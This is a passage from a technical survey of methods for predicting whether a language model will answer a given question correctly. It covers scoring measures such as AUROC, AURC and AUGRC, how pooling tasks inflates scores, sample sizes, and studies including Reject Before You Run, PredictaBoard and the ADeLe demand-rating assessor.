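The accuracy curve does not always rise with the threshold. If a user accepts every answer scored 0.6 or higher, 83% of the accepted answers are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers accuracy to 75%, because it removes two correct answers and keeps the incorrect one.

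The predictably valid region is the largest share of instances that the user can accept while the error rate stays within a limit ε:

PVR(ε) = the largest share accepted for which errors / accepted ≤ ε

At a tolerated error of 20%, the user can accept six instances with one error among them, so the region is 0.6. At 10%, one error in six is too many, and the region shrinks to the top three instances, or 0.3. *PredictaBoard* uses this measure to rank pairs of models and assessors. For the model that always fails, the region is 0 at any tolerated error below 100%.

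This measure has the opposite weakness, because a pair can score well on the model's accuracy alone. If a model is right 85% of the time and the user tolerates 20% error, an assessor that gives every instance the same probability has a region of 1, because the user can accept every answer. That beats the 0.6 in the example, even though the assessor contributed nothing. A joint score indicates which pair to use, but an assessor-only score such as AUROC is still needed to find out whether the assessor contributes to the result. The region also describes only one error limit, and the pair with the larger region at 20% may have the smaller one at 10%.

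### The area under the curve and its critics

Researchers summarise all thresholds with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. In the example, this is the average of the last column, 0.81. A random order would give 0.6 on average, and a perfect order would give 0.89.

Work on selective prediction, in which a model answers only the inputs it is likely to get right, uses the same curve turned upside down. Coverage is the share of instances accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the instances run from the most to the least confident and Rᵢ is the error rate among the first i, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

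AURC = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ

Lower values of this area are better, and in the example it is 0.19. It equals one minus the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so any criticism of one area applies to the other.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to confident failures. A failure at the top of the list counts in every Rᵢ, and it makes up much of the total in the first few. As a result, a better ranking can get a worse score.

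For example, if one of the four failures among the ten results comes third and the other three come last, AUROC is still 0.83 and AURC is 0.208. If the failures instead come fifth, seventh, eighth and ninth, AUROC falls to 0.79, but AURC improves to 0.187.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all instances, not just the accepted ones, before averaging over thresholds. For results that are simply right or wrong, their measure depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy (acc):

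AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

The example's AUGRC is (1/6) × 0.24 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.12, and lower is again better. The ordering with AUROC 0.79 has an AUGRC of 0.13, so it now ranks behind the example. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring an image classifier's confidence on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

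Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train language models to improve AURC directly. They consider its extra weight on confident answers an advantage, because a user will accept those answers at almost any threshold. This is a fair point for a user who means to accept only a small share of instances, but that user could measure the error rate at that share directly instead of averaging over thresholds they will never use.

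Because AURC weights confident errors heavily, it is also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. In one of Traub and colleagues' examples, a classifier made 446 errors, but most of the penalty in its score came from a handful of confident ones on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AUGRC seems the safer summary for comparing assessors in general.

### How pooling inflates AUROC

Test sets usually mix several tasks, which can make an assessor look much better than it is on any one of them. Suppose two tasks have the same number of instances, and the subject model succeeds on 90% of one and 10% of the other. An assessor that can only tell which task an instance belongs to predicts 0.9 for every instance of the easy task and 0.1 for every instance of the hard one. Its predictions within each task are all tied, so its AUROC on each task is 0.5.

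Over both tasks together, the predictor's AUROC is 0.90. In 81% of the pairs of one success and one failure, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, and the predictor orders them correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same task, so the predictor scores them equally, and each tie counts as half. It orders the remaining 1% incorrectly. The total is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

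Pooling tasks also makes the Brier score look better than it should. The predictor scores 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5, but within each task it does no better than forecasting that task's average success rate.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write the pooled figure as a weighted average:

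A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_across

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same group. It is 18% for the two tasks above. With a hundred tasks of equal size, half easy and half hard, it drops to 0.36%, so the ability to order instances within a task hardly affects the pooled figure.

Each group in the study consisted of one AI agent's repeated attempts at one problem, mostly in programming. More than 99.93% of the pairs of attempts compared in the pooled AUROC came from different groups. A predictor that used only the agent's failure rate in its other attempts at the same problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC within a problem was exactly 0.5.

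An assessor makes its forecast before the run and has the same input each time, so it cannot tell one attempt from another, and a within-problem AUROC of 0.5 is not a defect. But the score matters a great deal for monitors that watch a run and stop it if it seems likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early saves enough to be worthwhile only at a within-problem AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which problems were hard was still useful for deciding where to spend a fixed computing budget.

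Measures of a language model's confidence in its own answers show a similar gap. One such measure in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) had a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.58 among answers to the same question.

Pooling results from several subject models also inflates scores, because a predictor can score well using only the models' overall strength. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, measured this with results from 497 agents on 5,230 problems from 17 benchmarks. They assigned each agent an ability and each problem a difficulty, and predicted success from the difference. With difficulties fitted to the actual results, AUROC was 0.937. When they gave every problem the same difficulty, it was still 0.715. Giving each problem the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, although this predictor cannot rank problems within a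 benchmark by difficulty.

Pooling can even reverse a comparison. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* tested confidence measures on four sets of questions of very different difficulty. When the sets were pooled, a measure based on how widely a model's sampled answers differ had the best AUROC, 0.637, while one that compares the model's reasoning with the question's text, images and sound had 0.612. When AUROC was averaged over the four sets instead, the first measure had 0.602 and the second had 0.610. These gaps are small, but papers often rank methods on gaps of that size.

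The assessor with a pooled AUROC of 0.90 is valuable to a user whose future instances will come from the same mix of tasks, because accepting only the easy task cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%. It is worthless to a user with a single task. Researchers should therefore report AUROC within each task and for each subject model, and add the pooled figure only as a supplement. When they average the separate figures, they should state whether each task counts equally or in proportion to its number of pairs. A task on which the model always succeeds or always fails has no pairs and drops out of the average.

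### How many instances a strict limit needs

An error rate measured on a few accepted instances is weak evidence of the error rate on future instances. The region of 0.3 at 10% tolerated error is based on three instances, all of them successes. Even if the true error rate were 63%, three instances would all be successes 5% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the sample size for any limit. If the true error rate among accepted instances is 1%, the chance of seeing no error in n independent instances is 0.99ⁿ. To support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

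0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore takes 299 accepted instances with no errors, or 473 with one error. When there are no errors, the number needed is roughly three divided by the limit, which is about 60 instances for a limit of 5% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

These numbers count only accepted instances. If an assessor accepts one instance in ten, getting 300 accepted instances takes a test set of about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the user fixed the threshold beforehand. The predictably valid region is by definition the largest share of instances that stays within the error limit on the test data, so choosing the threshold and measuring the error rate on the same instances favours thresholds whose error rate is low there by chance. Choosing the threshold on one set of records and counting the errors on another avoids this. The same bias arises when the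 user picks the best of several hundred pairs of models and assessors on one test set.

Limits this strict also require very accurate success labels. If 1% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, even a flawless model will appear to fail on about 1% of instances, and the benchmark can't be used to show that any assessor meets a 1% limit.

### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the probabilities. If the user only needs to rank instances, for example to send the 50 riskiest of 1,000 insurance letters to a human checker, AUROC within that task is the natural choice. Calibration is irrelevant here because the checker reads the same 50 letters whether the assessor gave them a 5% or a 40% chance of success.

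Decisions about cost need calibrated probabilities, because the expected value of a run depends on them. The Brier score suits this use, and its calibration component shows whether the probabilities need correcting first. Winkler's score is more convenient for comparing predictions across models of different accuracy, and the logarithmic score is more convenient when failures are rare and expensive.

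For a fixed error limit, the measure to report is the predictably valid region, along with the number of accepted instances and the number of errors among them. A region of 0.3 is the same score whether it is based on 3 instances or 3,000, but only the larger sample could justify relying on the model at a limit of 1%.

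## Collecting test records and training a predictor on the question text

### Obtaining a result for each question

Building an assessor starts with the subject model's result on each question of a test. Published scores are mostly averages, so a researcher has to find a source that kept the individual results or run the model again. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing individual results should be required. Some large collections are already public. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one called measurement-db in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. After filtering, they had 17.7 million graded responses from 11,330 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark.

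The records in *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) cover 31,286 questions from ten benchmarks. Each model answered each question once, and a rule-based program marked the answer correct or incorrect.

The records also need to state how the model was run, because a model that can run code or think for longer may solve problems it would otherwise fail. An assessor trained on a mixture of settings would predict an average that may fit none of them. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* defines a subject as a fixed combination of the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and may give it tools), the harness version, and the reasoning effort, so the same model under two harnesses counts as two subjects.

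### Defining success

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers have to decide which of the possible answers counts. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use four definitions:

- greedy: the model answers once, always choosing the most probable next word, and the answer is right or wrong;
- majority vote: the model answers K times, and the most common answer is right or wrong;
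- pass@K: at least one of K answers is right;
- success rate: the share of K answers that are right.

The label can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are scored. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each attempt. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99% of the time. An assessor trained on that last measure, pass@5, would be badly overconfident for a user who runs the model once. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes.

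A success rate contains more information than a single result, but it takes many runs to measure. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 22 percentage points with five runs and 7 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues could run small models 50 times per question, but the largest model they tested only five times. The competition instead keeps every run as a separate result to predict, so a subject that attempted a question three times contributes three results.

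### How chance and grading errors limit the score

No assessor can predict the random part of an answer. If the true probability of success on an instance is p and the assessor predicts q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Ergun and colleagues point out that better prediction can reduce only the second term. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. An assessor that knew these probabilities exactly would have a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for always predicting the average. Its AUROC would be only 0.74. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the assessor is poor or that the model's results are largely random, and evaluators need repeated runs on the same questions to tell which.

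Grading errors have a similar effect. For example, a model might always get the same result on a given question, while its grader mismarks a random 5% of answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, an assessor that predicts every true result correctly will have an AUROC of 0.91 against the recorded labels. If the model is right 95% of the time, the AUROC drops to 0.75, because half of the recorded failures are correct answers that the grader marked wrong. The same grading error rate therefore lowers the AUROC more as models improve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues list automated grading and imperfect data among the limits on their own assessors' scores.

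Systematic grading errors are harder to notice because they can raise the assessor's score. If a grading program marks answers wrong whenever a unit follows the number, the assessor can learn which questions lead the model to write units. It will then predict the labels well but not whether the answers are right. Reading a sample of answers alongside their grades before training, especially those marked wrong, helps catch these errors.

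### Splitting the records

Results from several models on the same questions can leak information from the training set into the test set. Suppose ten models have answered every question, and a researcher puts a random 80% of the records in the training set. For any record in the test set, the chance that the other nine records for the same question are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The assessor would have seen almost every test question during training.

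Matched splitting, as in the data-wrangling experiment, keeps all the results for a question on the same side of the split, including those from repeated runs or different prompts. AIMS applies this rule within each benchmark and also reserves whole benchmarks for the final test, so competitors' programs are tested on questions from sources that are new to them.

The same question can still appear in both the training and test data under different names, because some benchmarks include questions from others. Ergun and colleagues removed every training question whose text exactly matched one in their test panel, which came to 48,178 exclusions across their sources. They acknowledge that this does not catch paraphrases or translations.

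The subject model's training data may also include the questions. To control for this, Lugoloobi and colleagues split LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by each model's release date.

### Fitting, recalibrating and checking against baselines

An embedding of the question is a convenient feature for the predictor because it can be computed before the model runs, but *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that it is the same for every model, setting and attempt.

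Fitting usually means minimising the cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over the training records:

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the success label and pᵢ is the predicted probability of success. *IntroLM* (2026) trains a predictor this way, using only the prompt as input, and notes that graded quality scores could replace the yes-or-no label.

A third set of questions, the validation set, is for choosing the settings and correcting the probabilities. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues used 6,000 questions for training, 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for the final test. They corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the predictor's raw output to the chance of success. Fitting the curve on the training questions would not work well, because a predictor is usually overconfident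 on questions it was trained on. They ran the final test once, after making all the choices.

Three cheap predictors show whether the assessor has learned anything useful:

- The model's average accuracy. Its Brier score can be hard to beat.
- The length of the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would be correct. The study also removed the part of every other feature that length could explain, to check that something was left.
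- Word counts. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words in a question and gives less weight to words that occur in many questions.

Predictors that ignore the question can do surprisingly well on a mixed test. Ergun and colleagues entered the AIMS competition with a 7.6-kilobyte program that never uses the question's text. It starts from the model's record on other benchmarks and updates that estimate as the organisers reveal up to 31 results on the new one. Its Brier score, averaged over the different numbers of revealed results, was 0.188, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. An assessor that reads the questions should at least beat a predictor like this.

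### "Reject Before You Run" (2022)

*Reject Before You Run* was an early test of this procedure on language models. The records came from 119 data-wrangling tasks in seven domains: dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units. Four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, produced about 146,000 results, with zero to ten worked examples in the prompt. Another 86,000 came from 22 models in Google's BIG-G family, with 2 million to 128 billion parameters and zero to three examples. All the models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from their answers, so chance should have had little effect on how well the predictor could score.

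Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained a random forest covering all the models. After a matched split, they had 194,000 records for training and 38,000 for testing.

On the GPT-3 results, the forest had an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-3's own probabilities for its outputs had an AUROC of 0.929 and a Brier score of 0.110. Most of the difference in Brier score came from miscalibration, which contributed 0.024 to the forest's score and 0.005 to GPT-3's. The refinement components were similar, at 0.111 for the forest and 0.105 for GPT-3. The researchers did not recalibrate the forest, but they suggest that doing so could have improved it significantly.

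They also trained the forest with different sets of features about the model and the prompt, always keeping the 54 text features. With the model's identity or its number of parameters, AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.917. Without either, it was between 0.865 and 0.869, and the Brier score rose from about 0.13 to 0.17. The number of parameters worked slightly better than the identity. The type of architecture and the wording of the prompt template made little difference. The number of worked examples also made little difference, but only because the text features already contain that information, since more of them are filled in when a prompt has more examples.

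To show what the assessor could save, the researchers rejected every GPT-3 instance with a predicted chance of success below 1%, which meant that none of the 100 trees predicted success.

| | GPT-3 failed | GPT-3 succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Kept | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |

The table adds up to 24,825 instances, although the paper's text gives 24,604. Based on the table, the rule avoided 21.5% of the runs and caught 46% of the failures (5,114 of 11,118), but lost 1.6% of the correct answers (226 of 13,707). Accuracy on the remaining instances was 69%, up from 55%. The forest made about 1,400 simple comparisons per instance, which is negligible compared with a pass through billions of parameters.

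The forest was also miscalibrated on the rejected instances. GPT-3 succeeded on 4.2% of them, at least four times as often as the forest predicted. This hardly matters for saving money, since a 4% chance of success is still poor. It would matter if each correct answer were worth 50 times the cost of a run, because running the model would then be worthwhile at a 4% chance of success but not at 1%.

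### PredictaBoard (2025)

*PredictaBoard* tested whether simple assessors also work on general knowledge and reasoning. It paired each of 41 language models with 12 baseline assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. It trained the assessors on the models' results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options, and used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, as the new distribution. Everyone uses the same records, so a developer can improve a pair by building either a better assessor for an existing model or a model whose failures are easier to predict.

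The results were much weaker than in 2022. Most pairs were near chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

This difference has a large effect in practice. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures form two equally wide bell curves. With an AUROC of 0.92, a user who tolerates 20% errors among the accepted instances can accept 71% of all instances, and one who tolerates 5% can accept 40%. With an AUROC of 0.7, these shares fall to 27% and 0.2%. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 can therefore help a user avoid some failures, but it cannot find a useful number of instances on which the model is nearly always right.

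### Why the two results differ so much

When Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues scored the four GPT-3 models separately, AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.918, about the same as the pooled 0.916, so pooling several models is not the main reason for the high score in 2022. Pooling mattered more for BIG-G, whose smallest models almost always failed. Its models averaged 0.83 to 0.84 when scored separately, compared with pooled scores of 0.89 for one half of the family and 0.88 for the other.

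Pooling prompts with different numbers of worked examples probably mattered much more. A prompt with no example doesn't show the model which format to produce. The largest BIG-G model averaged 57% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 35 points across prompts with zero, one, two and three examples, and it reached 78% with three. If there were equally many prompts of each kind, these figures imply that the model succeeded on about 5% of the prompts without an example and about three quarters of the rest. Predicting success only from whether a prompt contains an example would then give an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.857 for the assessor.

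For that model, the assessor's Brier score was no better than this kind of shortcut would achieve. Looking up the model's average accuracy for each number of examples would score about 0.15, while the assessor scored 0.164, partly because it was poorly calibrated. The assessor did better with the largest GPT-3, scoring 0.125, compared with about 0.16 for the same lookup and 0.21 for a constant forecast. Even there, the number of examples accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement over the constant forecast.

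Differences in difficulty among the 119 tasks must account for some of the rest, since reformatting a date and extracting the domain from an email address are unlikely to be equally hard. The paper gives no AUROC within a single task, so the size of this effect is unknown. The assessor had also seen other instances of the same tasks during training, because the matched split divided the data by instance, not by task.

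*PredictaBoard* offered fewer such shortcuts because it scored each model separately and MMLU-Pro questions look similar across subjects. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also add noise.

Later results fit this explanation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A random forest that used only simple word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues scored three mathematics benchmarks separately and found that predictors based on word counts had average AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.72. So predictors of this kind seem to reach 0.8 or more when they can tell easy tasks from hard ones, and 0.6 to 0.7 when they have to rank similar questions. Mixed prompts and tasks probably explain most of the gap between 0.92 and 0.7, but measuring how much would require reanalyzing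 the 2022 records one task and one number of examples at a time.

### Word counts, embeddings and fine-tuned language models

Representing a question by its word counts takes the least computation, and it sometimes predicts success nearly as well as any other method. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts predicted the success of small models on LiveCodeBench with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. These models solved 14% to 30% of the problems. The benchmark takes its problems from several programming contests that word them differently, so word counts may partly reflect which contest a problem came from. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that solved more than three quarters of the problems, word counts gave an AUROC of about 0.65. Question length alone gave an AUROC of around 0.6 for all the models.

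Word counts also predicted success on mathematics less well when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The model's accuracy rose from 87% at the low reasoning setting to 92% at the high one, while the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.58 for word counts and from 0.62 to 0.46 for length. These figures are averages over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 questions. The model failed two of those 30 at the high setting, so a third of each AUROC average there depends on how the predictor ranked two questions.

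Embeddings can recognise related questions that share few words, but simple ones lose a lot of information. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used GloVe, which assigns a fixed list of numbers to each word, and averaged the lists over the question. The average doesn't depend on word order, so "Is A taller than B?" and "Is B taller than A?" get the same one. A language model takes word order into account, and fine-tuning adjusts its parameters to predict success. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on the same records. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 subject models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

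| Test questions | Averaged word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, fine-tuning improved AUROC by only 0.035 and took far more compute. Training the embedding-based assessor for one subject model took 160 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor, or 4,500 hours for all 15 models. The fine-tuned assessor was also slightly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.043 against 0.032, though recalibration could probably fix this on familiar tasks.

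The gain from fine-tuning was much larger on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did worse than chance. For some strong models, the embeddings' AUROC was below 0.4, which is too low to be explained by chance. One likely cause is that leaving an easy benchmark out of the training data lowers the average success rate in what remains, while leaving out a hard one raises it. A predictor that falls back on the training average for unfamiliar text will therefore give the easy benchmark lower probabilities than the hard one, so it would score worse than guessing even if it had learned nothing.

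A strong language model can also judge a question's difficulty without training on test records. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 how hard each question would be for a typical AI system. On four of five large benchmarks, all except one that tested factual recall, its ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences in difficulty between questions. Claude was much better at judging the systems. On the same four benchmarks, its estimates of their accuracy explained 69% to 91% of the differences in accuracy between systems.

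The ratings improved predictions only slightly. In simulated runs of the AIMS competition, before any results on the new benchmark were available, the predictor had a Brier score of 0.250 without help from Claude. Adding the question ratings reduced it to 0.244. Adding Claude's estimate of the system's accuracy instead reduced it to 0.221, and adding both reduced it to 0.216. Even a current model appears to have difficulty judging how hard a question will be for AI systems from reading it. An overall rating also doesn't specify what makes the question hard, and a model that is weak at arithmetic but strong at law will fail on different questions from one with the opposite profile.

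## Predicting success from rated task demands

Rating a question on several scales can record what makes it hard as well as how hard it is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built an assessor on this idea, which they presented in a 2025 preprint and published in *Nature* in 2026. A language model first rates each question on 18 scales, which cover the abilities, knowledge and other requirements it demands. The assessor takes only these ratings as input, not the question's text, and learns from the subject model's test results which combinations of demands lead to failure.

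### The scales

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday facts. The last two cover atypicality and volume, which make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. Volume is how long a competent person would need to read and answer the question. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, but they require no more skill at arithmetic.

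Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and its rubric describes each level and gives three example questions. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, the researchers used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

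They used this rule to write the rubrics but did not measure the proportions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) keeps the same rubrics but tries to base the levels on people's actual results on each question. It uses a language model to estimate from those results what share of the world's population would succeed, then converts that share into a level on a logarithmic scale.

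A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and 100 for a good open-ended question.

### From ratings to a prediction

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the questions. Each prompt contained one rubric, one question, and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating a question on every scale therefore took 18 prompts. The table shows some of the ratings for two questions, a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man and an easy question about a population.

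| Scale | Medical calculation | Population question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 1 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |

A random forest turns the 19 numbers into a probability of success. One tree might first check whether the applied-science rating is above 4, and then whether unguessability is above 85. If a model failed most of the training questions that need advanced medical knowledge, the forest will give the medical calculation a low probability.

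Each subject model has its own forest, but all the forests use the same ratings, so each question needs rating only once. Training a forest took about four seconds on a laptop.

### The test battery

The researchers called their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Its 16,108 questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and cover law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and reasoning about dates, among other subjects. The researchers chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and took up to 500 questions from each task.

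The researchers began with 21,996 questions and removed about 16% that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, having a wrong answer key or having no objective answer. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the subject models' answers. The researchers dropped another 12% of questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. They checked 100 of the remaining grades by hand and found 98 correct.

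The 15 subject models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, a small OpenAI model without instruction training, to 84% for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers compared the demand-based assessor with the two text-based ones from the previous section, one using averaged word embeddings and the other a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested all three on familiar tasks, tasks left out of training, and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 subject models, weighted as before.

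| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures come from the preprint. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, the demand-based assessor's AUROCs are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, and its calibration errors on new tasks and benchmarks differ from those in the preprint by at most 0.002.

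On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor separates successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model, although it is better calibrated. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.055 higher than the fine-tuned model's, and its calibration error was less than a third as large. An AUROC of 0.75 is still modest, so a user with a strict error limit could rely on the AI for few questions.

Some of this advantage comes from using GPT-4o as the rater, since it is far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA used as the baseline. For a fairer comparison, Zhou and colleagues also used the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater, and AUROC was 0.803 on familiar tasks, 0.764 on new tasks and 0.714 on new benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model of the same size worked better on familiar and new tasks, while rating demands worked better only on new benchmarks, by 0.022.

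### How an assessor can do worse than guessing

On new benchmarks, the embedding-based assessor's AUROC was 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for the largest LLaMA model, so it tended to assign higher probabilities of success to inputs the model failed on than to inputs it got right. One likely cause, mentioned in the previous section, is that leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the training data.

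A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in ten benchmarks and 50% in ten others of the same size. An assessor that has learned nothing predicts the average of its training data for every new question. Leaving out an easy benchmark makes the average of the other 19 69%, while leaving out a hard one makes it 71%. The assessor therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to questions from the hard benchmarks, and its AUROC on the pooled predictions is 0.26.

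This effect should apply to every subject model, yet the embeddings had an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.69 for Babbage-002, so something else must have contributed. Averaged word embeddings mostly capture a question's topic, and questions on the same topic can be harder in one benchmark than in another. For example, the battery has 1,664 olympiad mathematics questions but only 214 from the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test. An assessor trained without the SAT could learn that mathematical words predict failure and then predict a low probability of success on the much easier SAT questions. Demand ratings reduce this problem because two questions on the same topic can get different levels.

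### Why reasoning models lost most

The demand-based assessor was also less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, mostly when predicting the success of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1 and by a similar amount for four of the other five reasoning models. It fell by 0.03 to 0.09 for non-reasoning models.

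Zhou and colleagues give two reasons. The battery has few questions that are too hard for the best models, which still often succeed at level 5, so the ratings do not sharply separate their successes from their failures. The benchmarks also cover different combinations of demands, so excluding one from training can leave no similar questions to learn from.

The second reason seems to explain more of the drop, because the shortage of hard questions also affects the familiar tasks, where the assessor predicted o1 well. But o1 failed only 16% of the questions, and if many of these failures came from a few benchmarks, leaving one of those out would remove most of the examples of one kind of failure. Testing this would require knowing how many questions o1 failed in each benchmark.

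### How many scales are needed

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with fewer ratings and with other designs. The table gives the weighted AUROC for each.

| Input to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
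| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| All 19, with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| All 19, with one forest for all models | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |

The six most useful numbers work almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks. They are unguessability and the ratings for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. However, the researchers picked them using assessors trained on the whole battery, so the benchmarks later treated as new had already influenced the choice.

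A single overall difficulty rating is a strong baseline on new benchmarks. When GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that rating alone had an AUROC of 0.699, slightly above the fine-tuned LLaMA's 0.692. Using the full set of ratings raised the AUROC by 0.048 on new benchmarks and by 0.109 on familiar tasks, so most of what carries over to an unfamiliar benchmark seems to be general difficulty. The full set was much better calibrated on new benchmarks, though, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.090.

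Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone predicted success on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.742. The researchers conclude that many benchmark questions are hard or easy for reasons unrelated to the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The last row shows a generic assessor, which the researchers call universal. It received the subject model's identifier along with the ratings and trained on 15 times as many records, but it did no better than the separate forests, probably because an identifier does not describe how the models differ.

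### The ability profile as a predictor

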